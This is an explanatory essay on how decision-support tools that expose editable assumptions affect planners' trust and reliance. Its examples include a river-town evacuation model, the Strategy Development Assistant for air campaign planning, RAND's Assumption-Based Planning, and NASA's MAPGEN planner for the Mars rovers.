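# How explicit, reviewable assumptions in decision-support tools affect trust and planners' judgement

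## What it means to expose an assumption, and how trust in a tool is measured

A decision-support tool is software, or a formal method worked through by hand, that gives a planner forecasts, options or recommendations but leaves the decision to people. Military staffs use such tools to compare plans of attack, water companies to decide when they need a new reservoir, and city governments to estimate where traffic will go if they build a road. These tools all rely on assumptions, which are things taken as true without being established, such as how fast a convoy drives, how much rain falls in a dry decade, or how many people move to the suburbs. Some tools show their assumptions and let the planner change them, while others return only an answer. Designers who show the assumptions usually hope that planners will trust the tool to the right degree and make better decisions with it. Whether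 planners do so depends a good deal on what the tool shows, and whether researchers can tell depends on how they measure trust.

### Emptying a town in four hours

Suppose a river town of 12,000 residents has one road out, and an emergency planner asks a tool how long an evacuation would take. The tool returns "4 hours". It assumes that each car carries 2.5 people, which makes 4,800 cars, and that the road carries 1,200 cars an hour. But roadworks have closed one of the two lanes, so the road now carries only 600 cars an hour and the answer should be 8 hours.

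A planner who sees only "4 hours" may know from her drive that morning that a lane is closed, but this doesn't help her much because she can't tell whether the number already allows for it. She can only accept or reject the number as a whole.

If the tool lists its assumptions of 2.5 people per car and 1,200 cars an hour, the planner can see at once that 1,200 is too high and that the evacuation will take longer than the tool's estimate. She can redo the division by hand because the model is so small. In a realistic model, where several hundred numbers feed into each other, she would know that the answer was wrong but not by how much, and she would have to call the analyst who built it.

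If she can edit the list, she enters 600 cars an hour and gets an evacuation time of 8 hours. She can also test assumptions she is unsure of. If families insist on taking both cars and the average drops to 2 people per car, there are 6,000 cars and the evacuation takes 10 hours. Or she can work backwards from the flood's arrival. If it arrives in 6 hours, 4,800 cars get out in time only if the road carries at least 800 an hour. She then knows to find out whether the contractor can reopen the lane, which is more useful to her than either the 4-hour or the 8-hour estimate.

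Editing an assumption is different from overriding a recommendation, where a planner changes the recommendation directly and leaves the assumptions behind it as they were. For example, she could cross out "4 hours" and write "8 hours". That figure would then be right, but if the tool also uses the 1,200 figure to work out bus timetables and shelter opening times, those would still be wrong.

Even the editable list leaves out the assumptions that every household has a car, that everybody is ready to leave at once, and that the road runs at capacity throughout. A tool can expose only the assumptions that somebody has noticed, and the person who built this one may never have noticed making these.

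### Four properties under one word

People who call a tool "transparent" may mean any of four properties, and a tool can have some without the others.

1. The tool states the assumption. "1,200 cars an hour" appears somewhere the planner will look.
2. The tool gives the assumption's source. The 1,200 might come from a count on that road last spring, from an engineering handbook, or from a guess in a meeting, and a planner would doubt these to very different degrees.
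3. The planner can change the assumption and see the result change.
4. Somebody watches the assumption after the decision. Here that would take a traffic counter at the edge of town and a duty officer with orders to act if the flow drops below 800.

A printed report can state and source every assumption without letting planners change any of them, while an interactive tool with sliders can let planners change every value without giving a source for the starting values. Monitoring the assumptions after the plan is approved depends less on the software than on the organisation that uses it, and is easy to neglect because the analysts have moved on to the next plan.

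*A Covenant with Transparency*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues for openness using the example of an invented pension fund manager called Rosemary. She has ten years' experience, and every indicator she relies on points to a long fall in share prices. Her company's expert system, a program for investment decisions, recommends raising shares to 90% of the portfolio. She can't follow its reasoning, so she can't tell whether it has considered a factor she overlooked or has malfunctioned. She will look incompetent if she follows the system and it is wrong, and she may lose her job if she goes against it and it is right. Even when she chooses well, she gets little credit, because people can attribute her success to the machine or to luck.

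The article recommends plain-English documentation, explicit and testable assumptions, and model parts that the user can inspect. It applies this to values as well as facts, since a model may have a built-in risk tolerance that Rosemary doesn't share. Similarly, in the evacuation tool, someone chose to plan for the average car and not for the last ambulance. The article doesn't propose letting Rosemary change an assumption and rerun the model, or having anyone monitor the model afterwards. Its argument is mainly about fairness to the person who takes the blame. It gives good reasons why Rosemary deserves to see inside the system, but no evidence that she would invest better if she could.

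Rosemary's system is a black box, a tool whose user cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. A tool can be a black box for three different reasons. It may be secret, because a company guards its formulas or a government classifies them. It may be undocumented, because the only person who understood the spreadsheet retired without writing anything down. Or it may be so complex that a planner with every equation in front of her still couldn't trace how they produce the answer. A contract can force a company to disclose a secret formula, and patient work can reconstruct missing documentation, but disclosure helps very little with complexity. A planner facing a complex model needs either a simpler model or a reliable summary of what the complex one does, and she then has to trust that summary.

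### What trust is, and what it should track

Much of the research on trust in tools starts from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied ideas about trust between people to machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. On their account, a person's beliefs about a tool shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Reliance is the action, meaning what the person does with the tool's advice. Trust and reliance can differ. A planner may trust a tool but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but use it because her superior insists.

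People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See describe real cases of both in their review. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first failure "misuse" and the second "disuse". More recent researchers mostly use the terms "over-reliance" for following wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

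Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the tool can do. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's reliability in the case at hand, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the evacuation tool is right on nine days in ten and wrong whenever there are roadworks. A planner who gives it 90% trust every day is right on average but trusts it too much whenever there are roadworks. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it doesn't follow changes in the tool's capability from one situation to the next. Functional specificity is the same idea applied to a tool's parts, as when a planner trusts its traffic forecast but doubts its count of shelter beds. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a tool goes from nearly always right to no better than chance, and the planner's trust slips only from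 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale, her trust has poor resolution.

The best theoretical argument for exposing assumptions seems to be that they help planners decide how far to trust a tool when it has no track record. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: performance (what the tool does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A planner who sees only the tool's answers can judge it only by performance. That may be enough if the tool gives fifty answers a day, because she soon learns how often it is right. But a town might evacuate once in a generation, so its planner has no track record to go on. A list of assumptions shows her some of the process, which gives her a reason to trust the tool less on a day when a lane it assumes is open has been closed.

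Exposing assumptions gives people an opportunity to judge a tool, but they don't always take it. Lee and See's review also collects evidence that trust responds to things with no bearing on quality. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, and a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. A neat table of assumptions could affect a planner's trust in a similar way, and later experiments found that making a model visible can make errors harder to spot. Because trust can be misplaced, the review's first recommendation to designers is to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." It adds that a simpler, less capable tool may sometimes be the better choice if people understand it well enough to know when to use it.

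### Asking people, and watching them

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they mostly ask people about it. *Understanding Is Key* studied railway signallers who work with ARS, software that sets routes for trains. The signallers rated 19 statements, including "I can count on ARS to do its job" and "I trust ARS", on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. According to Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, the most cited questionnaire is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 items, some about confidence and reliability and some about suspicion and deception, and people rate each from 1 to 7.

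Questionnaires are cheap and measure the attitude itself, but they have well-known weaknesses. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out that a rating reduces trust to a single number, although trust changes over time and between tasks, and that researchers new to the subject tend to write their own questions without validating them. Two studies that both report "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

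A trust score also has to be compared with the tool's reliability before it can show whether trust is well calibrated. Researchers usually do this by deliberately varying the reliability. In one experiment covered by *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), the experimenters lowered the system's accuracy from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then zero, and checked whether people's trust ratings fell with it. This method shows whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it is at the right level, because no one knows what accuracy a trust rating of 5 out of 7 should correspond to. About 40% of the 65 papers in the review measured trust by self-report, about 26% by behaviour and about 20% by both.

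Behaviour is easier to compare with the truth. The simplest measure is how often people accept the tool's advice, but this includes cases where they would have reached the same answer alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures that avoid this problem, both of which require people to give their own answer before they see the tool's. One is how often people switch to the tool's answer. The other, for numerical estimates, is the "weight of advice", or how far people move towards the tool's number. A planner who first guesses 10 hours, sees the tool's 4 and settles on 7 has moved half the way, a weight of 0.5.

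It matters whether researchers measure trust or reliance, because the two are only weakly related. Patton averaged the correlations from earlier experiments between people's stated trust in automation and their actual use of it. The average was .15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. The average is rough, because individual results ran from −.23 to .71 and some of the experiments were tiny (the .71 came from six people). A later journal review, Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings went up twice as fast as use did. Somebody who looked only at the questionnaires would therefore overestimate how much people's behaviour changed.

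*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, similarly found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (a correlation of .01). About two thirds agreed that they double-check before acting. The study could easily have missed a weak link, because it measured trust and checking with one statement each, most respondents were students, and it relied on their own reports of checking. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a trust score as a record of what people do.

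### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

A worked example shows how misleading a rise in trust can be. A tool makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. The planner accepts 60 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. After the designers rework the screen, she accepts 68 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a different, hypothetical redesign that helps her tell good advice from bad.

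| | Before | After the redesign | A different redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 30 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Total accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 96 | 76 |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 14% | 3% | 3% |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice accepted) | 67% | 93% | 27% |
| Right advice accepted plus wrong advice rejected | 70 | 70 | 90 |

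The actual redesign raises acceptance from 80 to 96, and the planner would probably report more trust as well. Under-reliance almost disappears, but over-reliance grows from 20 cases to 28. She still responds correctly to the advice 70 times, the same score she would get by accepting everything without reading it. The redesign in the last column lowers acceptance to 76 and is far better, so a rise in trust or acceptance alone is not evidence of improvement. The two kinds of error may also have very different consequences. A planner who wrongly rejects "4 hours" wastes some effort, while one who wrongly accepts it may leave people on the road when the water comes.

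Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and call this way of counting the "traditional view". Ten of the studies used it. Its main fault is that it records only the final decision, so it can't distinguish a planner who spotted a mistake in the advice from one who happened to disagree with it. Ten other studies used a stricter method, in which people answer before they see the advice. Researchers then check whether people switch when they were wrong and the tool was right, and whether they keep their answer when they were right and the tool was wrong. Neither method has been tested much on real planners, as the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices.

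Counting is even harder with plans, because every method above requires knowing which recommendations were right. A town evacuates once, so nobody sees how a different plan would have gone. A plan can also be right in one part and wrong in another. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same problem with language models, the software behind chatbots. People use some sentences and drop others over many exchanges, so there is no single moment when they accept or reject the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather judge reliance by outcomes, such as whether people achieved their goal, even if that sometimes means checking weeks later.

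Mixed initiative, in which a person and software can each propose, change or complete parts of the same plan, has the same difficulty. For example, the planner marks the lane as closed, the software proposes that the districts leave in turn, she moves the hospital to the front, and the software recalculates the timetable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this exchange can promote a more balanced interaction, and it does let the planner do more than accept or reject a plan. But it doesn't guarantee that she sees any assumptions. The software could keep reordering the districts based on a road capacity she never sees.

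A claim that a planning tool is transparent, and is better for it, therefore raises four questions:

- What could the planner see? A number on the screen, its source, or only the answer?
- What could the planner change, and did the rest of the plan change with it?
- Did trust track reliability, so that planners relied on the tool where it was right and held back where it was wrong?
- Did decisions improve, compared with what the same people would have decided without the tool or with a more opaque one?

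## An air campaign planner that listed its assumptions: the Strategy Development Assistant

In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built the Strategy Development Assistant, a prototype that listed its assumptions next to its advice and let military planners change them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the work as part of a programme to help commanders plan air campaigns. The designers, Russ and Valente, describe the prototype in *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*.

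An air campaign plan is a hierarchy of objectives. Planners start with a broad objective, such as stopping an invasion, and split it into narrower ones until each is assigned to a particular aircraft flying a particular mission. *Ontologies, Knowledge Bases and Knowledge Management* (Chalupsky and MacGregor, 2002), the project's final report, explains that planners used to work mostly in the other direction, from a list of targets, and that the reason for attacking any one target often got lost. A hierarchy shows which larger objective an attack serves, but not why the planners thought that objective called for this attack. The Assistant was an attempt to record that reasoning too.

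### Planners who wanted reasons

Software that could write a whole plan from a set of goals already existed, but Russ and Valente report that military planners were wary of it. Planners felt they needed to control every element of the plan and wanted to understand in detail why each objective had been split as it was.

Another team at the same institute heard much the same from Air Force planners at the Pentagon while building INSPECT, a program that checks air campaign plans for errors. Valente, Blythe and colleagues report in *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* that the planners wanted suggestions rather than definitive answers, with an explanation and a possible fix for every problem the program found. In one demonstration, INSPECT warned that the campaign would probably need a special fuel that no base in the area carried. The reasons it listed were that some objectives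 required reconnaissance, the U-2 was the only available aircraft with reconnaissance as its main mission, and the U-2 burns that fuel. It also gave three ways to resolve the warning, including one that allowed for its own information being incomplete.

Valente and colleagues conclude that black boxes are unacceptable for many key decisions in military planning because lives are at stake. A DARPA manager who worked on a later air-planning tool similarly told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that planners "never end up liking" plans that appear at the press of an "easy button". These accounts all come from people who built or commissioned the tools, and the INSPECT team worked closely with only five officers. The accounts are reasonable evidence of what planners asked for, but they do not show whether planners who get explanations make better plans.

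Russ and Valente wanted the Assistant mainly to speed up planning, rather than to provide explanations, by giving planners suggestions to start from instead of a blank sheet of paper. They suggest that in an emergency, a planner could let the tool split several levels of objectives with minimal input, then make all the corrections at the end. This would leave the planner with more assumptions to check at once than usual, and less time to check them.

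### From one objective to several

The Assistant worked alongside a separate plan editor, and planners were free to ignore it. A planner who wanted help would go through these steps:

1. The planner selects an objective in the plan and asks the Assistant to split it.
2. The Assistant searches a library of templates, each of which is a ready-made way of splitting one kind of objective. An outside expert's theory of air warfare supplied the content. The Assistant shows every template that suits the plan and the current situation, and the planner picks one. She can come back later and pick another.
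3. Each sub-objective in the template comes with the assumptions that would justify including it. The Assistant consults databases about the current situation, marks each assumption true or false, and recommends the sub-objectives whose conditions hold.
4. The planner reviews the list. Where she disagrees, she can change the value of an assumption, which may change the recommendations, or she can override a recommendation directly.
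5. The Assistant adds the sub-objectives she has chosen to the plan, where she can still edit them.

In the published example, the planner has asked for help protecting the sea lanes that ships use to supply "Blue", the friendly side. The table covers four of the sub-objectives in the template and simplifies the conditions, which the Assistant spelled out separately for damaging ships and for capturing them.

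| Sub-objective | Conditions for recommending it | No enemy ships in range | Enemy ships in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the sea lanes against air attack | The enemy can damage them using air power | Recommended | Recommended |
| Reduce the number of enemy air sorties against them | The enemy can damage them using air power | Recommended | Recommended |
| Destroy enemy naval forces that could attack them | The enemy can damage or capture ships at sea, and has naval forces able to attack or board them | Recommended | Recommended |
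| Defend the sea lanes against sea attack | The enemy can damage or capture ships at sea, has naval forces able to attack or board them, and has those forces within range | Not recommended | Recommended |

The databases show no enemy naval forces in range, so the Assistant leaves out defence against sea attack. Suppose the planner then hears from an ally that an enemy squadron left port last night. She changes "enemy has naval forces within range" from false to true. All the conditions in the last row now hold, so the Assistant recommends defence against sea attack. The other three recommendations don't change, because none of them depends on range. Destroying the enemy's naval forces was already one of them, since a fleet too far away to attack today may still be worth sinking.

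When the institute demonstrated the tool in 1998, the presenter made a change in the opposite direction, as the screenshots in Chalupsky and MacGregor show. The presenter set to false the assumption that the enemy could use air power to damage the sea lanes. Both air sub-objectives lost their recommendations, and the updated plan for the sea lanes still included destroying naval forces but had nothing about air attack. A change like this shows a planner that one wrong database entry about the enemy's aircraft could remove the plan's air defences, so that entry is worth checking.

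The Assistant listed its assumptions and let planners change them, but it showed less about where the values came from. The screenshots show "true" or "false" beside each assumption, in one column for the system's value and another for the user's, with no date or report name. Planners couldn't enter "probably". From the screen alone, they also couldn't tell whether "false" meant that a patrol had searched the area that morning and found no ships, or that nobody had looked for a week.

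### Why changing the assumption is better than changing the answer

The planner who has heard about the squadron could get the same result faster by ticking the box for defence against sea attack instead of changing the assumption. The plan would look the same at first, but the difference would appear when the situation changed.

If she edits the assumption, the Assistant records that this part of the plan depends on enemy ships being in range. Suppose the squadron was on exercise and returns to port three days later. Once the databases are updated, the system can find the decision that relied on the old information, warn her that the sub-objective may no longer make sense, and recommend removing it, which would free the escorts for other tasks. It can also warn her when a sub-objective she left out becomes necessary.

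If the planner only ticks the box, the system records that she wanted the sub-objective but not why. She might have wanted it because of the squadron, or because of a promise to escort an ally's ships, which would still hold after the squadron went home. Without a record of her reason, the system can't warn her when a later report shows that the reason no longer applies. Russ and Valente therefore think that editing makes the whole system more useful.

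Russ and Valente kept the override anyway, because they were "not so arrogant as to imagine" that the tool would always be right, and because users find it very frustrating when they can't fix a computer's output. The override is also useful because a promise to an ally matches none of the assumptions in the template. A planner who could only edit assumptions would have to enter something false about enemy ships to get the escorts she wanted, which would be worse than an override because it would put a false reason in the record. A text box where planners could explain their overrides might have helped, but Russ and Valente don't describe one.

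It is also unclear how much of the warning system existed. Russ and Valente write in one place that the Assistant can warn the user, and in another that its records provide a "hook" for other parts of the system to monitor the plan. Chalupsky and MacGregor call the records "infrastructure" for monitoring, and their annotated demonstration ends without a change in the situation or a warning. The prototype clearly kept the records that monitoring would need, but it may never have monitored a real plan.

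### Showing who had decided

Both the planner and the software could choose what went into the plan, so the screen had to show which of them had made each choice. Russ and Valente first displayed the recommendation and the decision separately. A bare check mark meant that the Assistant recommended a sub-objective, and a checkbox next to it showed whether the plan included it. They then needed to show whether the checkbox was following the recommendation or had been set by the planner.

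In the designers' first version, a small picture of a drawbridge, identical to the symbol for a switch in a circuit diagram, joined the check mark to the checkbox. When the bridge was down, the checkbox followed the recommendation, and when it was up, the planner controlled the checkbox. The designers thought the picture was clever, and it took up very little space, but they dropped it because they judged it too obscure.

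They replaced it with a pop-up menu that read either "Automatic" or "Manual". On Automatic, the Assistant could tick or clear the checkbox whenever the planner changed an assumption, while on Manual only the planner could change it. If she clicked the checkbox, the menu switched to Manual. If she chose Automatic again, the checkbox immediately went back to matching the recommendation.

The check mark stayed visible on Manual and kept changing with the assumptions, so a planner could see where her choices differed from the software's recommendations. This makes up for some of what an override loses. If she ticks a sub-objective that the Assistant doesn't recommend, the mismatch stays on the screen as a reminder, though it doesn't show a colleague on the next shift why she chose it.

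### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Like the evacuation tool, the Assistant could show only the assumptions that somebody had written down, in this case in its templates. For example, a sea-lane template that covers enemy ships and aircraft might not mention that a neutral country could close a canal, which would also stop Blue's supply ships. A planner who thought of the canal could add an objective in the plan editor, but the objective would have no assumption attached for the system to check later.

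Planners were supposed to be able to save useful templates for others, and a small experiment suggests that officers can extend this kind of software themselves. Valente and colleagues gave four Army officers a day's training and asked each to add four checks to a program that critiques battle plans, two with an editing tool and two without it. With the tool, the officers added more checks, worked faster and made fewer mistakes. A fifth officer, who had no programming experience, added two checks after a 45-minute demonstration. The researchers call these results preliminary. They also chose the checks in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether officers would notice that a check was missing.

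Assumption-Based Planning, a method that James Dewar and others developed at the research organisation RAND, is aimed at the problem of noticing. People work through it by hand on a plan that already exists. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, trace it to a US Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends forward, but trends are a poor guide to so distant a future, and after the Soviet bloc collapsed they became a poor guide to the near future as well. The RAND team started instead from what the Army's existing plans took for granted. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps:

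1. List the assumptions in the plan, including those that nobody has stated.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could plausibly overturn it.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show that a vulnerable assumption is failing or has failed.
4. Plan shaping actions, which help the assumption to hold.
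5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose Blue sends its supply ships without escorts because no enemy ships are in range. That assumption is load-bearing because Blue could lose the ships if it is wrong. It is vulnerable if the enemy has a fleet that could sail during the campaign. Empty berths in a satellite photograph of the enemy's port could be a signpost. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and that an adversary may try to fake one, so Blue might want a second source. Blockading the port would be a shaping action, and keeping two escort ships fuelled and ready would be a hedging action. In the Assistant, a planner can quickly check whether an assumption is load-bearing by flipping its value and seeing whether the recommendations change, but the tool has no equivalent of shaping or hedging actions.

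Dewar recommends looking for unstated assumptions by showing the list to an outsider, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. The outsider may add one that seems obvious to them but had never occurred to the planners. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. He was taken aback, but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had got far, so it was less surprised than it might have been but still not fully prepared. The team had more success in 1987, when it noticed that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers changed it to address that lead explicitly.

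Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, criticise the method from the viewpoint of engineers who support ships, aircraft and power stations for decades. They object that it lacks continuous review after planning ends and an explicit step for identifying what might make an assumption fail. The second objection seems overstated, because the method in the 1993 report includes identifying the events that could break each assumption and looking for more than one. But the first is a good one, since an organisation can file its list of signposts and never look at it again. The Assistant's designers had a possible remedy, which was to let software compare the assumptions with incoming data, but this works only for assumptions that a database can confirm or refute. A database of ship positions can show whether a squadron is in range, but probably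 not whether a neutral government is about to close a canal.

### Demonstrations instead of trials

Russ and Valente report no test with users. Four years after the 1998 demonstrations, Chalupsky and MacGregor wrote that the Assistant lets planners "more rapidly produce better, more detailed plans", but their chapter on the tool describes only demonstrations and does not compare plans made with and without it. Neither account includes a measure of trust. The case for the Assistant therefore rests on its design. In a simple trial, researchers could have entered a wrong value in the database, such as a nearby fleet marked out of range, and counted how many planners corrected it with the assumptions visible and with them hidden.

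INSPECT got further. Valente and colleagues report that it found unintentional errors in every plan their experts produced. This is direct evidence that it was useful, although it comes from the program's developers. According to IKCAP's project page, *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid*, the developers showed INSPECT at an Air Force experiment in 1998 and received funding to move it into a military planning system.

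Assumption-Based Planning has had many more users than the Assistant ever had. They include all the main US armed services, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. But its effect on decisions is hard to measure too. Dewar concedes that it is difficult to count surprises that never happened. Dewar and colleagues argue that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that following a single plan for years wouldn't prove it either unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and they consider theirs a success by that standard because Army planners had adopted it. But planners can find a method useful because it makes them feel thorough, so adoption is weak evidence that their plans got better.

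## Planning the Mars rovers' days: people and software sharing one plan

NASA planners used a mixed-initiative program called MAPGEN every working day for years, long enough to find out what they disliked about it. The Strategy Development Assistant, by contrast, may never have helped anyone plan a real campaign. Staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, used MAPGEN to plan the activities of Spirit and Opportunity after the two rovers landed in January 2004. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that by 2006 they had produced nearly two thousand plans with MAPGEN and its companion tools.

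Mars is too far away for anyone to steer a rover by hand, so the team sent each rover a full day's instructions at a time. During the main mission, they had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on what to do next and send the commands. Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its time or energy would be wasted. The Tactical Activity Planner turned these requests into a safe plan, then presented it at a meeting where scientists and engineers criticised it and decided whether to approve it. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by MAPGEN's developers Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, explains that planners had to understand a plan well enough to defend it at this meeting.

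### Three activities and one energy limit

MAPGEN worked from a written list of activities and the conditions on them. Flight rules protected the rover, for example by forbidding it to move its arm while driving. Scientists added their own conditions each day, such as a gap of at least 30 minutes between measurements of the haze in the atmosphere. Planners could also pin an activity to a fixed time, which they did mostly for radio contacts. Some entries were requirements and others were assumptions, such as how long an activity would take. A separate program, the Constraint Editor, let people view, add, change and delete the scientists' conditions.

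A planner could choose how much help she wanted from the software. "Plan all" filled the day with as many of the requested observations as possible. "Plan selected" added only the requests she picked to the existing plan, and "place selected" put a single activity as close as possible to a time she chose. She could also drag an activity along the timeline, and the software moved other activities to keep the plan valid.

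Suppose a rover can work from 10:00 to 14:00 and may use 400 watt-hours of energy in that time. The scientists request three activities.

| Activity | Duration | Energy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a rock with the arm | 90 minutes | 100 watt-hours | Not during the drive |
| Photograph the surroundings | 60 minutes | 120 watt-hours | Start at 12:00 or later, and finish before the drive |
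| Drive to the next site | 60 minutes | 200 watt-hours | Not while the arm is moving |

The planner first selects the arm measurement and the drive. The two can't overlap, so the software chooses an order, putting the arm measurement at 10:00 and the drive at 11:30. She then selects the photographs. The software schedules them for 12:00 and moves the drive to 13:00 so that the rover takes them before it leaves the old site.

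All three activities now fit in the time available, but they need 420 watt-hours. MAPGEN's simulation would show her the excess, which planners usually dealt with by deleting or shortening an activity. She cuts the photography by 10 minutes, which saves 20 watt-hours, and moves the drive earlier, to 12:50. If she later drags the photography to 12:10, the software pushes the drive back to 13:00. The software blocks any later start for the photography, because the drive would then end after 14:00.

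The software could just as well have originally put the drive before the arm measurement, and the planner might not have minded. But then the photographs wouldn't have fitted, because the rover would have had to take them, drive for an hour and use its arm for another 90 minutes, finishing at 15:30. MAPGEN kept its earlier ordering choices when it added a new activity, because this gave planners faster answers. So the planner couldn't have added the photographs, although there was room for them if the arm measurement went first.

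### Plans that a person could defend

"Plan all" worked as its designers intended, and Bresina and colleagues report that its plans contained nearly as many observations as possible. But planners rarely used it. The plans had no intuitive structure, so planners found them hard to explain at the approval meeting. The plans also didn't reflect preferences that MAPGEN couldn't record. For example, a scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't add that noon would be best.

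Planners often used "plan selected" instead, adding a few requests at a time. The resulting plans were similar, but planners could understand and adjust each stage, and they almost always had a complete plan ready if time ran short. Their understanding seems to have come more from building the plan themselves than from any explanation the software provided.

Building a plan in small steps works only if the earlier steps stay where they are, so the developers made the software look for a valid plan close to the planner's existing one. Aghevli and colleagues still concluded from the mission that planners can find it unsettling when activities "jump around" for no reason they can see, even when the software is fixing a rule violation. The planner may have chosen the old time for a reason the software had no record of. She also has to check whether anything else has moved, perhaps with very little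 time left before the approval meeting.

Planners wanted to freeze part of a plan while the software rearranged the rest. They also sometimes wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule, but MAPGEN didn't allow this because its reasoning depended on a consistent plan. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never got the chance to build it.

### Why an activity wouldn't fit

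The clearest lesson Bresina and colleagues drew from the mission was that planners needed better explanations, especially of why the software couldn't do something. MAPGEN could already give one kind of explanation, a minimal list of conditions that contradicted each other. Planners found these lists useful when editing the scientists' conditions. But the lists produced during planning could contain hundreds of conditions, too many for a planner in a hurry to use. Only the developers used those lists, to find bugs.

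Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, work through an example from the mission. A planner was trying to add a measurement of about 8 hours 40 minutes with an instrument on the rover's arm. A second measurement, of about 8 hours 10 minutes, had to follow it, and then the rover had to switch on a different arm instrument. The software had scheduled the switch-on before a radio contact with an orbiter about 12 and a half hours into the plan, which left no room for nearly 17 hours of measurements.

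The software had put the other instrument before the radio contact because the two couldn't overlap. Nobody had asked for that order, and MAPGEN's screen didn't show choices of this kind, so the planner could have read every condition the scientists had entered without finding the cause. The Strategy Development Assistant listed assumptions that people had written in advance, but here the software had added one of its own while planning.

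The original list of conflicting conditions had 49 entries. Bresina and Morris cut it to nine by simplifying the model and combining related entries, and their program then summarised these in a two-part message. The first part gave the earliest time the other instrument's measurement could start if the new one was to fit before it. The second part gave the latest start the current plan allowed for the old measurement, which was more than four hours too early, and listed the software's ordering choice as one of the reasons. The program also recommended taking the old measurement out of the plan, adding the new one, and then putting the old one back. Doing this moved the old measurement to after the radio contact, and the planner didn't have to give anything up.

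Bresina and Morris built these explanations into a standalone copy of MAPGEN rather than the version the mission used. They wanted to study whether the explanations made planners more effective, but there were very few planners and they were busy running the rovers. The example shows that planners can use an explanation to save an observation, but not how often they would have lost one without it.

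### From enforcer to adviser

NASA made bigger changes to the planning software for its next two missions to the surface of Mars, the Phoenix lander and the rover Curiosity. Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, confirm that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of Curiosity's planning software. Specialists in how people use computers had also spent 90 days studying the Spirit and Opportunity teams at work.

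In the design that Aghevli and colleagues describe, the planner has almost complete control over where activities go, even if the result breaks a rule. The software lists the broken rules and tries to explain the cause of each problem, but it doesn't repair anything until she selects "Fix Violations". It then marks each activity it moved and shows the change, and she can undo the repair. She can also switch off a flight rule, because mission staff sometimes authorise exceptions and the software's version of a rule may contain a mistake. A plan can therefore break a safety rule while she works on it, and somebody has to make sure that it no longer does before the commands go to Mars. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy (2011), in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, present the same interface as a way for users to experiment without fear of losing their work.

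Planners for Spirit and Opportunity kept using MAPGEN and got faster mainly by changing what they did before they opened it. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) reports that planning one Martian day at first took up to 4 hours. Five years into the mission, planning as many as three days often took less than 45 minutes. The paper credits this largely to an Excel spreadsheet in which staff drew up a rough outline of the day, often in under 15 minutes. Its formulas recalculated the timing and energy balance whenever an entry changed, so scientists knew roughly how much they could ask for. Most of the time, the planner then only had to inspect the plan in MAPGEN. The spreadsheet was much simpler than MAPGEN, but staff could write it only because months of operations had taught them what a typical day looked like.

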